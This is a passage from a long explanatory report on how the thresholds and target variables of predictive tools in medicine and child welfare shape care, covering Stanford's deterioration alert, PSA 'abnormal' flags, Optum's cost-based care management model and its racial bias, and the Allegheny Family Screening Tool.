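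But a hospital can't learn everything about the model from its own data. Local testing shows how often a score of 25 precedes sepsis, and does not by itself reveal that the vendor trained the model on billing codes or that the model uses antibiotic orders as an input. Those two facts largely explain why version 1 disappointed, and a model card covers this kind of information. A hospital with its own data scientists might work out both facts from odd results. A small independent hospital, which is less likely to test at all, would depend on the vendor to disclose them.

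Epic's customers may notice little difference at first. The company said in 2021 that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and Dutta and colleagues note that it gives them full details of how it developed version 2. After the repeal, their access to this information will depend on Epic's policy and each hospital's contract.

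## A deterioration alert: what the threshold changes in care

Even an accurate alert may make no difference to a patient, because a good nurse may already be at the bedside when it arrives. If clinicians would have acted the same way without the alert, whoever set its threshold has decided very little about that patient's care.

In the model in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), staff treat a patient with probability p₀ if no alert appears, and an alert raises that probability by Δ. The threshold determines only which patients get that increase.

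The share of alerts that clinicians accept is a poor guide to Δ. Suppose clinicians at one hospital act on 60 of every 100 alerts, but would have intervened for 55 of those patients without the alert. Clinicians at another hospital act on only 20, but would otherwise have missed all 20 patients. The second hospital's clinicians dismiss twice as many alerts, yet its alerts change care for four times as many patients (20 compared with 5).

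### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

Comparing all flagged patients with all unflagged ones doesn't reveal Δ either, because the flagged patients are sicker. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing only patients close to the threshold. If the threshold is 65, a patient whose score peaks at 64.8 is probably much like one whose score peaks at 65.2, and a single pulse reading might explain the difference. But only the second patient triggers an alert. If emergencies become steadily more common as scores rise and then suddenly drop at 65, the alert is the most likely cause of the drop.

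Researchers fit one line to the patients below the threshold and another to those above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. They must choose a bandwidth, which is how far from the threshold a patient can be and still be included. A narrower bandwidth makes the patients more similar but includes fewer of them, so the estimate is noisier. The method also assumes that nobody deliberately moves scores across the threshold and that nothing else relevant changes there.

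### How Stanford arrived at 65

Epic, which sells the sepsis model, also supplies the Epic Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals use. Every 15 minutes it combines 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100. The score reflects the risk that a patient will die, have a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care or need a rapid response team, a group of emergency staff who come to the ward.

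Stanford's hospital tested the index on 6,232 of its own patient stays before using it (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022, *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows*). Epic's accuracy figures had included events soon after the prediction, but Stanford counted only events 6 to 18 hours later, because shorter notice would leave staff too little time to respond. The AUC by this measure was 0.71, lower than Epic had reported.

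The hospital chose a threshold of 65, where sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20%. Four out of five flagged patients would not deteriorate within the prediction window, and the tool would miss four out of five who did. A focus group of clinicians agreed that the alert would still be useful, as long as it did not replace the ordinary checks.

Stanford also decided what clinicians would see. It hid the score, showed only a high-risk flag, and told staff in its message that the patient's risk was "greater than 20%". But 20% was the average risk for all flagged patients in the test, so patients whose scores had only just reached 65 probably faced a lower risk than that.

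The alert went to the patient's nurse and physician and prompted them to hold a huddle, a short conversation guided by a checklist of possible causes and responses, such as new orders, a transfer to intensive care or a talk with the family. They had to consider these options but were free to choose none of them.

### What happened at the threshold

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients on four Stanford wards in 2021 and 2022. They compared patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold of 65. This group had 963 patients, ten of whom had no data on age and other illnesses. Of the remaining 953, 603 stayed below the threshold and 350 reached it.

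The main outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The table shows the estimated change at the threshold and its 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Change at 65, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of care | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
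| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Escalation of care or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Escalation of care, with no alerts sent | +2.7 | −3.7 to 9.1 |

A fall of 10.4 percentage points means about one in ten patients at the threshold avoided an escalation because of the alert. The interval runs from one in five to one in 125. The study found no clear effect on deaths, but it was too small to rule out a substantial increase or decrease.

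The last row is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis for patients whose scores the software calculated but did not show to clinicians, because the alerts had not yet started or the ward was not in the pilot. Escalations did not fall at 65 among these 1,731 patients. By a rough calculation from the two intervals, the 13-point gap between the real and placebo results is larger than chance would usually produce. Age and other illnesses did not jump at the threshold either.

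The result is more sensitive to bandwidth. A standard procedure selected 6.09 points, which gave a fall of 11.9. The researchers suspected that one outlying data point had distorted that selection, so they used 7 instead. The estimate favoured the alert at every bandwidth they tried, from 1 to 15 points, but above 9 points the interval included zero. Another team that chose a slightly wider bandwidth could therefore have called the study inconclusive.

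Using each patient's highest score may also bias the analysis. A patient might reach 66 on Monday, get treatment because of the alert and never score higher, when without it she would have reached 80 on Tuesday. The analysis groups her with patients who were never that ill, which makes the patients just above the threshold look sicker and hides some of the benefit. Gallo and colleagues expected any such bias to understate the alert's benefit.

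Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows that the bias could understate or exaggerate an alert's benefit. An alert may also lead nurses to take more readings and record worse ones, which raises later scores. In one of Hait's mathematical examples, a real fall of 4 points appears as a rise of 1, while in another the bias slightly exaggerates the benefit. Hait doesn't reassess the Stanford data, but the bias is probably small there, because Gallo and colleagues found no unusual bunching of scores around 65 and little or no delay between a patient first reaching 65 and reaching their peak score.

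I would be more cautious about the outcome itself.

Clinicians decide whether to call a rapid response team or move a patient to intensive care, so fewer escalations could mean either that patients stayed well or that staff who had just held a huddle felt less need to call for help.

RWJBarnabas Health, another hospital group, uses the same index in 11 hospitals and counts patients as high-risk above a score of 60 (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). It sends the alerts directly to rapid response teams. After it began doing so, rapid response calls for high-risk patients rose from 25.3% of stays to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% (Rutgers Health, *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*). Under Stanford's main outcome, the extra calls would have counted as harm, even though the death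 rate fell.

The RWJBarnabas study compares patients before and after the change, which is weaker evidence than a comparison at a threshold. The hospitals also trained their staff as part of the same programme, which may explain some of the difference. Closer monitoring may also have pushed some milder cases above a score of 60, which would lower the death rate in the high-risk group without saving anyone.

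### Why an alert can matter to people who already know

Stanford's physicians often complained that they learned nothing new from the alert. Li and colleagues accept that many already knew the patient was at risk, but found that they often had not acted on that knowledge. Nurses who disagreed with a physician often had not felt able to act, and with the alert they had an instruction to start the conversation.

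In a survey that 30 of 52 nurses answered, about 90% said the tool changed how they cared for patients. Bedside nurses checked flagged patients more often, and charge nurses, who run the ward during a shift, changed which nurses cared for which patients. Half of the 19 resident physicians in another survey said they took no action themselves on alerts, but 64% said the nurse had contacted them after one.

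Aghion and Tirole's model, which explains real authority by who is informed, fits this case only partly, because the physicians already had the information. Stanford's designers shifted some control from physicians to nurses by changing who was expected to speak first, without changing either group's formal authority. Gallo and colleagues evaluated the score, the alert and the huddle together, so their study can't show how much each contributed to the effect.

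The hospital aimed for huddles in only 50% of flagged cases, since most flagged patients would not deteriorate. Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023) later reported adherence of about 70%, though physicians documented very little of their part.

### The "abnormal" flag on a prostate test

A laboratory's flag is a simpler way to test the effect of a label, because it doesn't trigger a huddle. The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test measures a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. No level is clearly normal or abnormal, but laboratories set an upper limit and mark higher results "abnormal".

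Lewicki, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests*, applied regression discontinuity to 38,042 screening tests at the University of Michigan. The limit there is 3.5 for men in their fifties and 4.5 for men in their sixties, so a result of 4.0 is abnormal the day before a man's sixtieth birthday and normal the day after.

The university had no alert or protocol telling doctors how to respond to a high result. Even so, the flag multiplied the odds of a repeat test within six months by about 14, of a referral to a urologist by 10, and of a scan or biopsy by nearly 14. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 5% of men just below the limit were referred, ten times the odds would mean that about 34% of men just above it were. Lewicki and colleagues warn against relying on the exact sizes of these effects, but the men's estimated cancer risk did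 not jump at the limit, so a difference in risk doesn't explain them.

Doctors in Michigan could see the PSA level itself, unlike the Stanford clinicians, who saw only a flag. They could have treated results of 3.4 and 3.6 alike, but mostly didn't. They kept some discretion, since only about half of flagged results led to a referral and a quarter to a scan or biopsy. Still, whoever adopted the limits, which were based on data from the 1990s, had considerable influence over who got further tests. The study doesn't show whether the extra tests helped the men who had them.

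### How often clinicians dismiss alerts

The common claim that clinicians ignore or override between 49% and 96% of alerts refers to drug-safety systems, which warn about prescriptions, according to *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026). *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* repeats the range in a discussion of predictive models. A threshold should have little influence if clinicians ignore most alerts, but this range may not apply to deterioration alerts.

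Recent figures for predictive alerts vary widely, partly because researchers count different things:

| Alert | Response |
|---|---|
| Sepsis, two emergency departments in San Diego | Nurses closed 5.9% without a response |
| Risk of death, hospital inpatients | Doctors disagreed with 15.7% of the alerts they answered |
| Prescription errors, found by machine learning | Clinicians accepted 57% |
| Cancer progression, sent by email | Physicians answered 12%, and disagreed in 17% of their answers |

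The San Diego figures come from *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). Each nurse there received fewer than two alerts a month, which probably made the alerts easier to take seriously. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a physician immediately. The prescription figure comes from *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, and the email figures come from *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*. Physicians who didn't answer an email may still have read it and acted on it.

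A response to an alert doesn't prove that the alert changed care. In *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System*, nurses acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts, but for 52% of the alerts they answered that the doctor already knew and treatment was under way. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said helpful alerts were good to know about but often didn't change treatment, and they rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

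The figure for risk of death comes from *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026). The study's alert prompted doctors to discuss a patient's goals for care, and doctors who agreed with it were much more likely to record such a discussion or refer the patient to palliative care. This is good evidence that doctors kept real authority over flagged patients, although some may have agreed because they were already planning the conversation.

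The same study tested whether the doctors' judgment improved the predictions. A doctor's agreement with the alert predicted death within 30 days about as well as raising the threshold from 25% to 50% did, and neither was much better than chance. The doctors' agreement identified more of the patients who later died than the higher threshold did.

Response rates should also affect where a hospital sets the threshold. In an example from Chan and colleagues, 10% of people seek a service unprompted and 60% do so if flagged. With 40 places for 100 people, it is best to flag the top 60, but with 10 places only the top 30, because extra requests would crowd out people in greater need. In their simulation based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, common ways of setting the threshold lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit. A threshold chosen largely from past accuracy, as Stanford's was,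 may need to change once the hospital sees how staff respond.

### Patients who never trigger an alert

Dismissal rates leave out the patients below the threshold. At Stanford, 9,125 of the 9,896 patients with complete data never reached the threshold of 65, and in the hospital's own test the tool missed 80% of those who deteriorated. Clinicians had no alert to accept or override for patients below the threshold. They could still notice a problem on their rounds, just as Omar could have phoned Ruth, but the tool did not prompt them to look again.

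If Gallo and colleagues' estimate is right, patients whose scores peaked just under 65 had about ten more escalations per 100 than they would have had with an alert. That difference came from a threshold the hospital had set before they were admitted, not from a nurse's or physician's decision about any of them.

The effect estimated at a score of 65 doesn't show what an alert would do for a patient who scores 50, so it doesn't mean the threshold should have been lower. Gallo and colleagues suggest that hospitals could find out by moving the threshold in steps and measuring the effect at each one.

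## Care management: predicting cost in place of illness

Stanford could have moved its threshold, but that would not have changed the order in which the model ranked patients. That order depends on the target variable. The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from care management, where a commercial tool ranked patients for extra help by how much their care was likely to cost.

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems limit places and use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

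Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access that outside researchers rarely get. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, they could see one tool's inputs, scores and target variable, and what later happened to the patients. Their data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool was Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum sells to hospitals, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*.

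### Two thresholds

The hospital used each patient's score in one of three ways:

| Position in the ranking | What happened |
|---|---|
| Above the 97th percentile | The system automatically identified the patient for enrolment |
| 55th to 97th percentile | The patient's primary care doctor received information from records and claims, and a prompt to consider enrolment |
| Below the 55th percentile | No referral |

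Unlike Ruth's 20%, a percentile threshold doesn't correspond to a particular level of risk. It sets the share of patients selected, so 3% always land in the top group, however ill or well they are. These patients were identified automatically, but that didn't guarantee enrolment. Only 1.3% of the sample were enrolled, so most of the top 3% can't have joined.

### How an accurate forecast produced the gap

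The model used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs, but not race.

Less was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, by an average of $1,801 a year. A model that predicts spending well has to reproduce that difference, so Black patients needed to be sicker than White patients to get the same score from the model. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

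Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 compared with $7,540). The tool scored Black patients only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile on average compared with the 50th for White patients. This roughly matched the difference in spending but not the much larger difference in illness.

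A count of illnesses is an imperfect measure because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. If Black patients were also more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap was wider than one illness.

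Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover doesn't explain the lower spending. The study points to distrust of doctors, doctors' own biases, and poverty, which makes it harder to find transport, child care or time off work. Black patients had less planned surgery and saw fewer specialists, but their emergency visits and dialysis cost more. *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020), an investigation for the health news site STAT, describes a White patient whose score was four times as high as that of a Black patient with very similar health problems.

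A routine accuracy check would not have revealed a problem, because the tool predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

### What a different target would have changed

If Black and White patients with equal scores were equally ill, the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. To get this figure, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. The same exercise raised the Black share at every threshold above the 50th percentile, so the hospital could not have solved the problem by moving its threshold.

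The 46.5% was calculated from each patient's actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which no tool knows in advance, although it is often quoted as what a fair tool would achieve. A more realistic figure comes from three models that the researchers trained on the hospital's own data, with the same inputs and method but a different target for each. The table shows how much of each outcome fell among the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

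| Target variable | Total spending | Avoidable spending | Chronic illness | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses that flare up | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from spending to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the three models' accuracy notably similar. That is fair for avoidable spending but understates the difference for illness, since the third model's top group contained about 40% more illness than the first's. The choice of target changed the scores themselves, and therefore which patients came up for help, whereas the choice among sepsis definitions at Mass General Brigham changed how accurate a fixed set of scores appeared.

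### How far doctors corrected the ranking

Doctors had formal authority over the patients referred to them, and they had the patients' records as well as the score. If frontline judgment can repair a badly chosen target, it should have shown here. The researchers compared actual enrolment with four simulated rules, each enrolling the same number of patients:

| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all chronic illness |
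|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health, ignoring the score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The doctors' choices raised the Black share from 18.3% to 19.2%, about a tenth of the way to 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that gives the doctors too much credit, because by the researchers' own test, chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

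The last column reflects poorly on the doctors, because the patients who enrolled had no more chronic illness than a random selection from the same score levels would have had. Choosing patients at those levels by predicted health would have covered almost twice as much chronic illness. Most of the possible correction therefore did not require enrolling anyone from a lower score level.

There are innocent explanations for who was enrolled, but they don't show that the doctors corrected for the tool predicting cost instead of illness. A doctor who took the score for a measure of illness would have had no reason to look harder at a Black patient in the middle of the ranking. Enrolment also depended on the patient's clinic, on continuous insurance and on not living in a nursing home. A doctor may have passed over a very ill patient with good support at home for one with fewer illnesses who was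 struggling to manage them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for things people care about that a model's target leaves out, and a count of illnesses leaves out many such things too.

### The manufacturer's response

The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis. The company then repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores.

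The researchers and the company then changed the model's target from future cost to an index that combined health and cost, and kept its data, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues kept working with the company without pay, aiming to put a better target into a future version. The 84% comes from a test on past data and doesn't measure how many more Black patients any hospital enrolled.

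*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the finding as limited to one algorithm at one medical centre. That is true of the evidence about doctors, because the enrolment decisions come from one hospital, but the national replication makes the evidence about the target variable much broader.

Optum publicly called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The company said the cost model was only one of many elements hospitals should use to choose patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. Doctors' expertise had barely changed the result at the one hospital where anyone had measured its effect.

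### New York's letter to UnitedHealth

On 25 October 2019, a day after the study came out, New York's financial services superintendent and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the tool was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. In their view, relying on past spending favoured White patients, who had had better access to care. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they cited a state law that bars insurers from relying on, producing or advancing a discriminatory algorithm.

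The regulators pursued the company that had chosen what to predict, not the hospitals that had used the predictions to select patients. They could do this partly because UnitedHealth also owns the country's largest health insurer. A rule for insurers would not obviously apply to a software firm with no insurance business, or to a hospital that bought that firm's product.

New York later extended its rules to tools that insurers buy from others. Under a July 2024 circular, insurers must test outside data and AI systems and are responsible if those systems lead to biased decisions, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. But the circular covers underwriting and pricing, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for a tool that picks patients for extra nursing.

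### Did the tool do what its buyers asked?

UnitedHealth said the study had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". Brian Powers, one of the study's authors, told Medicare Agent News (2019) that the tool did a great job of predicting cost, but that the problem lay with organisations that used cost as a stand-in for need.

The defence has some merit. Many hospitals had signed contracts with insurers under which they bore part of the financial risk of their patients' care, so they had reason to want to know who would be expensive. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) accepts that some developers explicitly want to find high-cost patients to reduce spending. Predicting cost was also the industry standard, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used tools by how well they did it. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call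 the manufacturer's choice reasonable, because the programme was partly meant to save money and the costliest patients might benefit most.

Even a hospital that cared only about money should have wanted a different target. Care management increases spending on primary care and help at home, and saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so the relevant figure is avoidable spending. In the researchers' experiments, the top group chosen by the model trained on total spending accounted for 18.7% of avoidable spending, compared with 21.5% for the model trained on avoidable spending. The figure for the model trained on illness was 18.2%, and its top group had the highest share of Black patients. A hospital could therefore have switched to predicting illness and given up almost none of the savings it expected.

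Vendors also encouraged buyers to confuse cost with need. Ross found that product descriptions for the most widely used tools emphasised finding the neediest patients, and that none of the developers warned users about racial disparities. Buyers who relied on these descriptions received forecasts of cost without clearly having asked for them.

The buyers still needed to ask what the tool predicted. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) give an example based on their first study, in which the head of a population health team calls the tool a "risk engine". When asked which variable it predicts, the team lead is confused and says that it predicts risk. The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts total medical costs over one year. They compare such a tool to a genie that grants a wish too literally. On this account, the defence describes the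 model accurately but leaves out the people who chose what it would predict, some of whom worked for the vendor.

### Whether buyers now examine the target

Ross counted at least half a dozen common products besides Optum's that predicted cost in a similar way. Milliman (2020), which sells its own risk scores, said that most such algorithms were designed to predict cost, not illness, and reported tests of its own models for racial bias.

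There is little evidence that buyers have since changed their habits. In the national survey, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias rose between 2023 and 2024, but a bias test doesn't necessarily examine the target. A hospital that compared predicted with actual costs for Black and White patients could truthfully report that it had tested for both accuracy and bias, and Optum's tool would have passed. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues warn that no automated check can reveal a wrong target. Someone has to write down what the tool should predict and compare that with what it does predict. If the target is wrong, the vendor may not allow the tool to be retrained on another one, and the hospital would then have to collect other data or stop using the tool.

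UC Davis Health in California built its own care management model, which predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit within 12 months. A team that included health equity specialists met over two years to examine the model for bias (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025, *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*). They tested it on 114,311 people and found that it underestimated hospitalisation for Black and Hispanic patients relative to White patients.

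The team compared the two outcomes separately and together, but the target was "predetermined" because managers needed to reduce unplanned stays and emergency visits. The threshold, the 60th percentile of risk, was based on how many staff were available to contact patients, much as Ruth's 20% was.

This target is probably better than total spending. In the 2019 study, Black patients made nearly twice as many emergency visits as White patients, so predicting those visits would be less likely to push Black patients down the list. But it still measures the use of care, so a seriously ill person who stays away from hospital all year counts as a good outcome. The UC Davis audit would not detect this mistake, because it checked the predictions against recorded hospital visits.

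## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports that a child may be at risk and staff must decide whether to investigate the family. The tool predicts whether a court will order the child removed from home. The agency using the tool helps bring about that outcome, whereas the hospital visits that the UC Davis tool predicts depend mostly on patients and their doctors.

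The county commissioned the tool instead of buying a finished product. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) invited proposals in 2014 and chose a team of academics led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, according to the department's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county also paid for an ethical review and outside evaluations, and published them. It later gave its data and the model's weights to critics, so outsiders know far more about this tool than about most commercial ones.

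### One report, from the phone call to the visit

Gerchick and colleagues audited the tool in 2023 for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes an invented family with three children, aged 5, 10 and 15. Suppose a caller reports that the youngest is often left alone.

State staff sort the report first. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a caller alleges physical or sexual abuse, so the tool does not affect whether those cases are investigated. Neglect, truancy and parents' drug use fall into a second category, which made up 82% of reports after the tool's launch, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). The county can investigate these reports or close them.

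A call screener at the county then checks the caller's account, adds anyone else in the household, and looks the family up in a data warehouse that links child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records. After reading these records, the screener runs the tool, which estimates the probability that a court will order each child's removal within two years and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in the data used to develop the model. A score of 20 therefore means the top 5% of estimated risk, but courts remove fewer than half of the children who get it.

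The three children in the example score 5, 10 and 18, but the screener sees a single label for the whole family, "high-risk protocol", instead of the scores. The software sets the decision to "investigate", and unless a supervisor changes that, an investigator visits the home. Allegheny County DHS (2024) stresses that neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so it can't directly influence a decision to remove a child. The visit does become part of the family's record, which the model may use if someone calls again.

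On Boos's scale, the tool is a "preparing" system for most families, because the screener sees a score and decides freely. For families with scores at either end of the range, it is closer to an "offloading" system, because a default decision applies unless a person overrides it.

### Who set the defaults, and how they moved

The academics built the model, but the county decides what a score sets in motion. Its rules have changed several times:

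| Rules | Outcome predicted | Default: investigate | Default: close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, from August 2016 | Removal, or a new report | Any child scores 18 or more for removal | None |
| Version 2, as of April 2019 | Removal | A score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | All scores below 11, and all children 12 or older |
| April 2024 | Removal | A score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | All scores 12 or below, and all children 7 or older |

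Version 2 replaced version 1 in December 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS (2019). In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) write that they stopped predicting new reports partly because a family in a custody dispute can attract many calls about the same complaint. Predicting new reports also overstated the risk to Black children, because people call about them more often. Screeners had found that families who scored high for new reports often didn't seem to need an investigation. None of the hospital studies described frontline judgment changing a tool's design, as it did here.

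Under version 2, supervisors had to justify in writing any decision to close a high-risk case. The high-risk default covered 24% of reports in 2019 and the low-risk default 4%. The county later extended the low-risk default to families whose youngest child is seven or older. For a low-scoring family whose youngest child is eight, staff therefore went from having full discretion to receiving a recommendation to close the case. The county held community meetings about the project, but, as *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) points out, the outside stakeholders named in its process evaluation were largely professionals, advocates and funders.

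The county had moved to a third version by early 2023, and in October 2026 its website still described the tool as in use. The website says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the target variable is removal, which depends on what an investigator reports and what a judge decides. A child can also suffer harm that nobody notices. The designers trained version 2 only on children whom the county had investigated, 45,801 of 82,211 records, so the training data didn't show what happened to the others.

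Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the concern that the model predicts how the system responds to families instead of the danger to children. They therefore compared scores with records from Pittsburgh's main children's hospital. High-risk children had 1.73 times the odds of treatment for an injury, and the link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). As a check, the designers looked at cancer, which a maltreatment score shouldn't predict, and they report no strong correlation. That is true for all children combined, but high-risk non-Black children had 1.68 times the odds of cancer treatment, slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injuries. The hospital data show that high scores are associated with more injuries, but not that the score identifies maltreatment specifically.

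### What the ACLU's audit changed, and what happened

Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model and changed one design choice at a time, using county data on reports from 2010 to 2014. Giving a whole family its highest-scoring child's result had a large effect.

About 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance of having at least one child who scores that high would be 15% for a family with one child and 39% for a family with three (1 − 0.85³). Siblings' scores resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller, but larger families are still more likely to have a child with a high score. In the audit, the household rule labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high-risk. When the model scored children individually, the shares of Black and non-Black families were similar at most scores. Black households also scored higher than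 other households of the same size, so family size doesn't explain the gap.

For the same invented family, with the same predictions from the model, the county could have shown the screener the score of the child the caller was worried about, which was 5. That child is under seven, so the low-risk default wouldn't have applied, and the screener would have seen a low score and had full discretion.

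The audit also tested the model's inputs. In 27% of Black households, someone had a juvenile probation record at some point, compared with 9% of other households. Removing all probation data lowered the model's AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing every input that records whether a person has "ever" been in jail, on probation or eligible for public benefits had the same small effect. The model also used records of county behavioural health services, which don't include parents' visits to private therapists. In some pairs of records that differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used the county services, the scores were up to three points apart, enough to move a family from 15 to 18 and so from full discretion to a default investigation.

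These results show that the designers didn't need the disputed records for accuracy, at least as they measured it. They also show that dropping the records would have had a limited benefit. Among reports that listed five or more people, the gap between Black and other households in recommended investigations was 17.4 percentage points with the "ever" inputs and 15.6 without them.

The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published. The county had already told the Associated Press that it used data linked to disabilities as inputs because they help predict removal, and that it knew of no concerns about them from earlier evaluations or community feedback (Fortune, 2023). The audit suggests that the behavioural health data helped very little with prediction.

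The Justice Department also took an interest. According to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, a lawyer filed a disability discrimination complaint with the department's civil rights division for one family, the Hackneys, and filed or helped with similar claims for two others. Critics have mostly addressed the county rather than the tool's academic designers, which fits how both the county and the designers describe the arrangement. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues list "agency leadership and ownership" among the reasons the tool succeeded in *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*.

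### When the screen showed the wrong score

Staff can reject the labels the audit describes, and a technical fault let researchers see how often they did. During the first version's early months, the live system wrongly read some inputs as zero, so screeners sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared both sets of scores with staff decisions in 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

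The tool changed which cases staff investigated. Once it was in use, they investigated 71% of high-risk cases, up from 58% of the cases that would have counted as high-risk before the launch. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as it could.

Staff sometimes overrode the tool. They investigated 66% of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They did more to correct scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Families who should have been labeled high-risk were about as likely to get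 a visit whatever score staff saw.

Screeners may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They had read the family's records and heard the allegation, and both would have pointed to the right answer without a score. The screeners still had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because they were informed before the tool produced its score.

But human review protected children from the tool's misses better than it protected families from its false alarms. Apart from the very highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff discounted scores that were too high. More than half of the families wrongly marked for mandatory investigation were investigated. This may be because a screener faces far worse consequences for closing a report on a child who later dies than for ordering a needless visit.

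### Racial gaps with and without the staff

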